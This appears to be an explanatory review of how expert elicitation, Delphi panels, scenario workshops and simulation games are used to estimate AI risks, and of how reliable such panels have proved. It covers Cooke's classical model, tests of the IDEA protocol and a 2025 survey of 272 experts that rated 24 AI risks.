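# Expert and stakeholder workshops on AI risk: how they work and how reliable they are

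## What these sessions ask people to judge, and how they are run

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements from people who know a subject, usually along with how uncertain they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, and health agencies use it when clinical trials leave a question open. In recent years governments, researchers and companies have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), asking specialists how AI could cause harm, how likely each route to harm is, and what would block it. Some organisers also invite stakeholders, meaning anyone who affects or is affected by the risk, whether or not they are experts on it. In participatory foresight, organisers and stakeholders explore possible futures together, with or without assigning probabilities.

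The sessions vary widely in format and output. One is a two-hour video call, while another uses online questionnaires over three months. Some produce a table of probabilities, and others produce four short stories about the future.

### Risk pathways

A risk pathway is a chain of events leading from an AI capability or failure to a harm. Telephone fraud makes a simple example. A criminal uses a program that imitates voices to pose as a grandson in trouble, and asks the grandmother for money. Four things have to happen in order:

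1. The criminal finds a recording of the grandson's voice.
2. The grandmother picks up the phone.
3. She believes the voice.
4. Her bank lets the payment through.

Organisers who want a list of pathways would ask what else a criminal could do with an imitated voice, and participants might suggest calls to a company's accounts department. For a ranking, organisers would ask whether fraud against families deserves more attention than fraud against companies. For probabilities, they would ask how often each step in the chain succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded.

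Suppose the answers are 80%, 50%, 20% and 50% (the figures are invented). Multiplying them gives 0.04, so 4 attempts in 100 end in a payment. A criminal without AI, who has to mimic the grandson himself, might convince only 5% of grandmothers at the third step, and then 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The difference between the two results is called the uplift from access to AI. The same calculation can be used to find where a defence would help. For example, if a bank halves the last probability by delaying first payments to strangers, the total also halves.

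In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the level of risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts the chain, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the harm. With 10,000 attempts a year and an average loss of £3,000, the fraud costs £1.2 million a year with AI and £300,000 without it. AI may also raise the number of attempts, since a program can make calls all day. If a criminal has two independent routes to the money, with success rates of 4% and 10%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or 13.6%.

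The product is only as accurate as the conditional estimates. People who answer calls from unknown numbers may be more trusting than average, for example, in which case an estimate for grandmothers in general would be too low at step three. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that most current models of AI risk assume that such estimates are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Splitting the chain into smaller steps does not necessarily help. Each step becomes easier to estimate, as Murray and colleagues explain, but the experts may picture different mechanisms for the same step, and they miss routes that a broader question would have covered.

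### Why organisers rely on judgement

Nobody can check a model of AI's worst outcomes against past records, as an insurer can with a model of flood risk, because the catastrophes have not occurred and, as Jackson and colleagues add, near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for such records would defeat the purpose of assessing the risks. Knol (2010) similarly justifies elicitation in general on the grounds that some policies have to be made before conclusive evidence exists.

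Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap. Developers and researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and a high score shows that a system can do those tasks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call capabilities indicators of risk rather than measures of it. In the fraud example, a test might show that a program fools nine listeners in ten, but not how many criminals will use it or whether banks will stop the payments. Real opponents also adapt, while most benchmarks keep conditions fixed so that researchers can compare systems.

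Experts supply the missing links, though Jackson and colleagues see this as partly a stopgap for shortcomings in the tests. They warn that relying heavily on elicitation shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement, and that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Expert judgement works best for interpreting thin evidence, and when there is no evidence, a percentage can seem better supported than it is.

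### The stages of a session

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* explains how to run an elicitation stage by stage. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote it for conservation biologists, but organisers of AI risk sessions have borrowed the procedure almost unchanged. It needs a coordinator, a facilitator for the discussions, an analyst, and a "problem owner" who will use the answers. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks for 20 to 30 questions.

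Organisers first choose the participants. Age, experience, publications and peer recommendations help them find candidates but do not predict who will judge well. Past performance on closely related questions does predict this, but organisers seldom have records of it. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend a varied group of about 10 to 20 people who understand the questions, though they note that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. Selection can also bias the result, because the people who are invited and accept may hold different views from the field as a whole, and recruiting more people in the same way would not remove that bias. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than other experts do.

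At the briefing, organisers explain the purpose, run through the questions and ask participants not to discuss them with each other yet, though they may consult anyone else. Practice questions, for example on the weather or share prices, get people used to the format. Deciding how much background to hand out is harder because of anchoring, the tendency to fix on an initial number and adjust too little away from it. Even an irrelevant figure in a briefing pack can become an anchor. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold background material back until after the first estimates. In their pilot on AI and malware, Murray and colleagues instead gave the experts a baseline probability at the outset. A baseline can help because few people know both AI and the field in which it might do harm, but the experts' estimates are then no longer independent of it.

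A question has to specify the time, place and units. "How many people in the UK will lose money to an imitated voice in 2027?" comes closer to this than "Will voice fraud become serious?", which specifies none of them. Presentation can also change people's answers when the substance stays the same, an effect called framing. For example, people can react differently to a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of avoiding one. Hemming and colleagues want at least two subject specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to check the draft questions. Experts can still misunderstand a question. After the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' responses because later conversations confirmed that they had done so.

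Each participant then makes a private estimate, where two further errors arise. Availability is the habit of judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Overconfidence is greater certainty than one's accuracy warrants, and it typically leads experts to give ranges too narrow to contain the truth as often as they expect. The usual countermeasure is to ask four questions in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. Starting with the extremes makes people think about how the answer could be very low or very high before a best guess anchors them. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the last question, because few people can say how confident they are in their own confidence.

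One expert may be 60% sure of her range and another 90%, so the analyst converts all ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 20, with limits of 10 and 40, and is 60% confident in that range. The analyst converts it to an 80% range by multiplying the distance between the best guess and each limit by 80/60, which gives limits of roughly 7 and 47. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which letting people choose a confidence level and then converting their ranges reduced overconfidence.

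During the discussion, participants see everyone's answers on a graph, labelled with codenames. The facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. Participants compare how they interpreted the question and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The main danger is conformity, in which people move towards the view of the majority or a senior member for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Codenames only partly prevent deference to senior members, since a professor who defends a number aloud is easy to identify. A second danger is group polarisation, in which people who already leaned one way lean further that way after talking.

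Participants again revise their answers in private, so nobody has to back down in public. They can also anchor again, this time on their own first answers. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert estimated 0.50 or lower, but a single very high answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. This example illustrates the method at its best, and only tests on many questions with known answers can show how typical it is.

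Aggregation combines the individual answers into one. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, distinguish behavioural aggregation, in which the group talks until it agrees on an answer, from mathematical aggregation, which uses a formula. The formula may be a mean, a median, or an average that gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For rare catastrophes, the choice of formula can greatly change the result. If four people put the probability of a disaster at 1% and a fifth puts it at 50%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 1%.

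Good reporting therefore includes the individual final estimates, the combined figure, and a record of every step. Reports often fall short of this. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that appraises treatments for England's health service. 23 of them used expert judgement, but only 4 appraisals contained specific detail on how the companies obtained it.

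### Four formats

A Delphi study is a survey run over several rounds. Participants answer a questionnaire and give their reasons, then see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, showing participants histograms of the ratings along with the written comments, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Participants can't defer to a senior colleague because they never meet, but some pressure to conform remains because the histograms show where the majority stands. The organisers also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved effort but made those answers the default.

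Delphi studies often report "consensus", but the word has no fixed meaning. According to Soares and colleagues, researchers have defined it as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. For ratings on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Experts look into the questions and estimate alone, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then estimate alone again. A formula combines their estimates. The pace can vary enormously. In the two-hour malware pilot, Murray and colleagues gave each of five questions 15 minutes: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for revision. Seven and a half minutes is very little time to understand a technical task and estimate the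 probability of its consequences. They split the experts into two groups because some members' opinions tend to go unused in larger ones.

The slower version can take too much of the experts' time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts made two rounds of estimates in their own time, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, led the discussion. A single model of a ransomware attack required 50 estimates from each expert, all with a range and a rationale. To prevent fatigue, Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Murray and colleagues spread the task over a longer period and report that one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

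A scenario workshop produces descriptions of different futures. The one set out in the UK government's facilitation worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) takes about three hours and twenty minutes. Participants bring at least ten "critical uncertainties" (important developments that are hard to foresee) from an earlier meeting. In groups of four to eight, they restate each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant line in each. Crossing the two winning lines makes a square with four quarters, each representing a different future. In the worksheet's example, one line runs from a short pandemic to a long one, and the other from cross-border collaboration to national isolation.

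The groups then spend 15 minutes on each future, describing how work, schooling, politics and daily life would differ from today. They discuss which future surprised them and which feels most comfortable, and name all four on a common theme, taking care not to save the attractive name for the future they prefer. Afterwards the organisers write the futures up as narratives. In an optional last step, participants imagine living in each future and make three recommendations for present policy. The vote matters a great deal because the scenarios are built only around the uncertainties that win it.

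In a role-playing exercise, participants act out a possible future instead of describing it. Facilitators set the opening situation and assign roles, the players pursue their roles' aims and respond to one another, and a debriefing follows. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it firm rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. The three lead facilitators drew their lessons from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The game is meant both to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. These purposes are somewhat at odds, because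 a game designed to make players aware of a danger is weak evidence of how probable that danger is.

### Calibration, the Brier score and scenarios

When a session does produce probabilities, they can in principle be scored for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an expert gives ten ranges and states 70% confidence in each, about seven should contain the true value.

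The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a single number on the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each event, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the results. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that six of ten events happen:

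- Ana gives every event 60%. Her errors are 0.4² = 0.16 for each of the six and 0.6² = 0.36 for each of the other four, so her score is 0.24.
- Ben gives every event 90% and scores 0.33. His overconfidence leaves him worse off than if he had said 50% throughout.
- Chloe gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. She scores 0.20.

Ana and Chloe are both perfectly calibrated. Chloe scores better because she can also distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, which is what a decision-maker needs.

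The score is much less useful for rare disasters. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the sum of squared errors and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001. The forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but it would take a very large number of questions with known outcomes to tell which is right. Organisers can instead test experts on seed questions, but they then have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to events without precedent.

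Scenarios cannot be scored against what later happens. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, stresses that they explore what can happen and do not predict what will. The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) likewise describes scenarios as accounts of what the future might be like. A workshop that produces four scenarios is not giving each a 25% chance, and it has not failed just because one of them never happens. It can fail, for example, by producing an incoherent story or leaving out the possibility that mattered. Barnett and colleagues also quote the view that scenarios are always selective and political, even when they are meant to be neutral.

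Treating one kind of answer as the other leads to errors. Adding detail to a story can only lower the probability that all of it comes true, because more things have to happen together. But detail also makes the story easier to picture, which can make it seem more likely through the availability heuristic. A group that spends an afternoon on a vivid scenario and then estimates its probability therefore has reason to distrust the estimate.

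## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

For more than fifty years, researchers have tested expert panels on questions whose answers they could look up or wait for. The panels estimated the discharge of an Australian river, the number of beef samples carrying salmonella, or the chance that a government would release a prisoner by a certain date. Hardly any of the questions concerned AI, but the panels' record is relevant because the organisers of AI workshops took their procedures from these fields.

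### Delphi experiments

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and ran a series of experiments on it in 1968. The panellists were students from the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered almanac questions in groups of 11 to 30. RAND compared face-to-face discussion with the Delphi procedure and found that discussion made the group's estimate less accurate more often than not.

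Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found 16 studies that compared Delphi groups with a plain average of people's separate answers. Delphi did better in 12 and worse in 2, with 2 ties. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

A tally of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. The panellists were also often students, which could make Delphi look worse than it is. The method is supposed to pool what different specialists know, and students who all know roughly the same things have little to pool. The questions were often general knowledge, which could make Delphi look better, because somebody in the group may remember the answer, as nobody can with a question about the future. Rowe and Wright warn that general conclusions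 are difficult because the typical laboratory version differs from Delphi as its inventors conceived it. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies.

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite reviews in which panel members' answers converged over several rounds without becoming more accurate. They conclude that participants need to see each other's reasons as well as their estimates.

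### Cooke's classical model

A Delphi panel normally gives every member equal weight. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to members who had shown they could judge their own uncertainty. Analysts have since used his method, which he called the classical model, to assess volcanic hazards on Montserrat, the burden of food-borne disease and the future melting of ice sheets.

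Each expert first answers a set of seed questions from her own field, typically about ten. For each question she gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which are the values she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions the true answers should fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

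The calibration score measures the mismatch between these expected shares and the actual ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formula. Each interval contributes s × ln(s/p), where s is the actual share, p is the expected share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum over the four intervals, called the relative entropy, is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. This sum is multiplied by twice the number of questions and compared with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large such mismatches become through luck alone. The score is the resulting p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

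Suppose three experts each answer 20 seed questions:

- Dana's true values fall into the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The shares match exactly, so the statistic is 0 and her score is 1.
- Emil's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and each inner one contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The four add up to 0.311, and multiplying by 40 gives about 12.4. His score is about 0.006.
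- Farah's counts are 0, 10, 10 and 0. Her statistic is 4.2 and her score is 0.24.

Emil is overconfident, because 8 of the 20 answers fell outside his ranges when only 2 should have. Farah's ranges are too wide, since they contain every answer, but 20 questions are too few to show this clearly. An expert could therefore keep a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges.

To prevent this, Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that includes every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that extended range. If the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three numbers scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the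 width roughly doubles the score here.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. If Dana's average information score is 0.55 and Emil's is 1.15, her product is 0.55 and his is about 0.007. She gets about 80 times his weight even though his ranges are half as wide. Calibration usually affects the weight more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of around 10,000 in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions, while even a factor of two is notable for information scores.

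The analyst then mixes the experts' probability distributions in proportion to their weights. In the standard version, experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the mixture the best score on the seed questions. Calleo observes that one or two experts usually end up with almost all the weight.

Most experts do badly on these tests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies carried out since 2006 had a calibration score below 0.05. Calleo found the same proportion among 453 experts in 45 published studies, but he also found that the usual calculation is too harsh because it treats the seed questions as independent. In one panel on political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number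 of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A single worldwide surge could raise all eight numbers and make a well-calibrated expert fail. Calleo estimates that in three such panels, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the seed questions in all 45 studies carried only as much information as half that number of independent ones, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 would drop from 75% to 53%.

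### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke's weights take longer to produce than a plain average, because somebody has to find good seed questions and every expert has to answer them. In 2008, Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens published results from 45 studies in which performance weights outperformed plain averages. Researchers have disputed since then whether the extra work is worthwhile. One objection is that Cooke and Goossens scored the weighted panels on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises another objection, that the comparison may have favoured Cooke's method because it measured performance as calibration times information, the same formula that produced the weights.

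Researchers can seldom score panels on their real target questions, because the answers rarely become known. Instead, they set aside some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and score the panel on the ones they set aside. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, did this first, removing one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he sampled, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then to 40 studies and found no significant advantage.

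Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The panel's probability of tails then drops to 32%, even though the toss it has to predict is the missing tail. Removing a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the panel appears about a hundred times worse than it is.

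They therefore set aside a fifth of the questions at a time. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and they averaged the results over all of them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. The performance-weighted panels' combined score was 3.4 times that of the equally weighted panels on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the questions held back for the test. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, including most of the earlier ones, and performance weights did better in 42.

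On the held-back questions, the weighted panels had a lower average calibration score than the equally weighted panels (0.43 against 0.54), but they scored better overall because their ranges were narrower and therefore much more informative. Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. A narrower range may help an engineer a lot in choosing between two designs, but someone preparing for a catastrophe may care more that the true value falls inside the range, and for that purpose equal weighting did at least as well.

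Results also vary greatly between panels. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how Colson and Cooke split the questions. The quality of the best expert partly explained such differences, but the number of experts and the number of seed questions did not. Performance weighting helps when the panel includes someone well calibrated. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights on all 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to the panel's entire weight, depending on which three questions were left out.

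The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on, and recommended discussion instead. In a published reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that they had ignored extensive public data on expert performance. He and his colleagues later tested whether experts differed only through luck by randomly redistributing the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration would be expected to exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

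This is good evidence that some experts were better than others across the questions they answered. But weighting the experts also requires estimating how much better they were, and ten questions may be too few for that. The shuffle also can't distinguish a poor judge from a good one who was tired all day, since both would do badly throughout.

Calleo's simulations suggest a compromise, which is to weight experts by performance without a cut-off. He created panels of eight artificial experts, some of them biased or overconfident, weighted them on 20 seed questions, and scored the panels on 40 new ones using a different measure from Cooke's. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which gives most of the weight to one or two experts, the panels gained little or nothing. More seed questions may also help. *Uncertainty-Aware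 Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering a standard test. The panel got 85.9% of answers right with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty. The evidence supports using performance data, but gives much less support to giving most of a panel little or no weight because of their answers to ten questions.

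Mixing experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians can also reduce error, and it requires no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their mixed distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted mixture and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted one. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and mixing them.

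Another common shortcut is to average the limits of the experts' ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6. This range is as narrow as each expert's own, even though both experts think the quantity probably lies outside it. A mixture of the two distributions would keep substantial probability on both original ranges.

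### Tests of the IDEA protocol

The RAND experiments were evidence against letting experts talk to each other. Under the IDEA protocol, experts still talk, but they make private estimates before and after the discussion. Two tests show how the second estimates differ from the first.

One test took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten used IDEA to answer 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. For each question, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants' Brier scores improved after the discussion, and that their ranges narrowed.

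Participants who posted more comments and sources also had better scores, perhaps because discussion improves judgement or because diligent people both post more and forecast better. Posting was not significantly related to the width of the ranges, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident because they saw each other's numbers. Participants who gave narrow ranges were not significantly more accurate than those who gave wide ones, so ranges that shrink after a discussion are not proof that the group has learned something.

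Talking also makes the experts' answers less independent, which could cancel the benefit of having several experts. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* finds, from answers to geopolitical questions, that the loss of independence was modest and that better group accuracy made up for it. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

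In the other test, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, including the starfish density described earlier, the water temperature and the catch of coral trout (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. Monitoring agencies later supplied the true values for 13 of the 14 measurements.

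Participants typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates. About two thirds of the changes brought the estimate closer to the truth, and 36 of the 44 people who changed anything became more accurate overall. The largest corrections usually came from clearing up misunderstandings.

The group averages improved much less. When a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time. Six of the eight groups still became slightly more accurate, because the improvements were larger than the setbacks. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, a difference of one question in 13. The typical width of the ranges did not change. These groups had combined their ranges by averaging the limits, which Cooke and colleagues call a severe mistake, but the ranges missed the true value only slightly more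 often than they should have. That could be luck, because there were so few questions.

Neither test had a control group that gave a second estimate without discussion. People may improve just by considering a question twice, and these results cannot separate that effect from the effect of discussion.

In the reef study, too, neither experience nor reputation predicted who would judge well. Colleagues had recommended none of the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. The only clear difference was between men and women. Women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, although women's ranges were also somewhat wider. Colleagues had nominated men as experts more than twice as often as women.

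### From seed questions to events without precedent

All of these tests used questions that somebody could later answer. Panels on AI risk often have to judge events that have never happened, and it is unclear how much a good record on answerable questions predicts accuracy about such events.

Some evidence suggests that skill carries over between similar questions. In the IARPA tournament, Hanea and colleagues grouped the best forecasters of one year together the next year, without telling them that the group was special. That group outperformed the others in every year they tried this, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and Goossens also found that teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, so the scores seem to reflect real expertise. The case for seed questions is strongest when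 an expert fails them. If the true answers keep falling outside her 90% ranges on questions in her own field, there is little reason to trust her ranges on harder questions.

The first objection to seed questions concerns what they measure. Hemming and colleagues distinguish three abilities: knowing a subject, expressing that knowledge in numbers, and adapting it to new circumstances. Seed questions test the first two fairly well, but a question about last year's measurements may hardly test the third, which matters greatly when judging an unprecedented event. Cooke and colleagues concede that the cross-validation results might not extend to the questions the panel was convened to answer if experts' scores reflect conditions peculiar to the seed questions.

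Cooke's method also has a problem with small probabilities, which the Brier score can hardly test. His seed questions ask about quantities, and his score checks only whether the true values fall outside an expert's 5th-to-95th percentile range about as often as they should. It cannot show whether an expert can tell a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-a-thousand event.

A test also provides less information when the same surprise can affect many of its seed questions. Calleo shows that when every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would probably be correlated, because many answers depend on how fast the technology advances. A panel that did well in a year of steady progress might have all its ranges wrong in a year of sudden progress, and adding more questions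 from the steady year would not reveal this.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose a middle position in *Scalable Delphi*. They treat good calibration on similar, checkable tasks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an estimate of something nobody can observe. They also say that estimates should move in the right direction when relevant evidence is added, and that the reasoning behind them should address that evidence.

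They applied these tests to panels of language models. In one experiment, they took published results on how often various AI agents succeeded at hacking tasks, hid one agent's result, and had the panel estimate it from the others. For the two most capable models they used, the correlation between estimates and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three sets of tasks, which is very good for seed questions. On one of the three sets, however, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent whose results the panel could see. Experts face the same difficulty when they estimate what the next generation of AI systems will make possible, since those systems may outperform all the ones they have seen.

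## The 2025 Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

In autumn 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists to estimate the probability of harms, most of which have no precedent. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts on average estimated at least a 10% probability of a catastrophe within five years. News sites and software vendors soon repeated this finding. How much it means depends on what counted as a catastrophe, how the researchers combined the answers, and who answered.

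### Design

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into categories such as "governance failure" and "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Panellists came from 37 countries and needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

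For each risk, a panellist spread 100 points over five levels of severity. Putting 15 points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% probability that the risk would cause harm on that scale by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
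| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts to mitigate them. Panellists also rated how vulnerable various groups and economic sectors were to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it. Everyone also chose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most.

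Between the three rounds, panellists saw the group's ratings and comments, along with a language model's summary of the comments. Saeri and colleagues made the raw data public but published no figures on how far the ratings moved. Their supplement contains only written comments, which show that some panellists reconsidered. One changed their severity scores for competition between AI developers after reading arguments that cutting corners could lead to severe harm. Another raised their rating of education's vulnerability to failures among interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. A third panellist kept their estimates for overreliance on AI.

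The researchers chose these excerpts to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so they can't show how common such changes were. Since earlier answers were the default, an unchanged rating could mean that a panellist had deliberately kept it or had moved on without reconsidering it.

### Results

Five risks had the highest average severity when the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
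|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose skills, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems.

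The order within this group is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from the panel's answers, so the intervals measure how much an average depends on which panellists took part, but not whether the panel as a whole was too pessimistic.

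Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected damage, because each step on the scale represents roughly a hundredfold increase in money lost. Suppose one panellist is certain that a risk will cause "substantial" harm, and another splits their points evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic". Both answers have a mean severity of 3, but the first implies an expected loss of at most $100 million and the second at least $50 billion. The column showing the probability of catastrophe is more useful to someone trying to prevent the worst outcomes.

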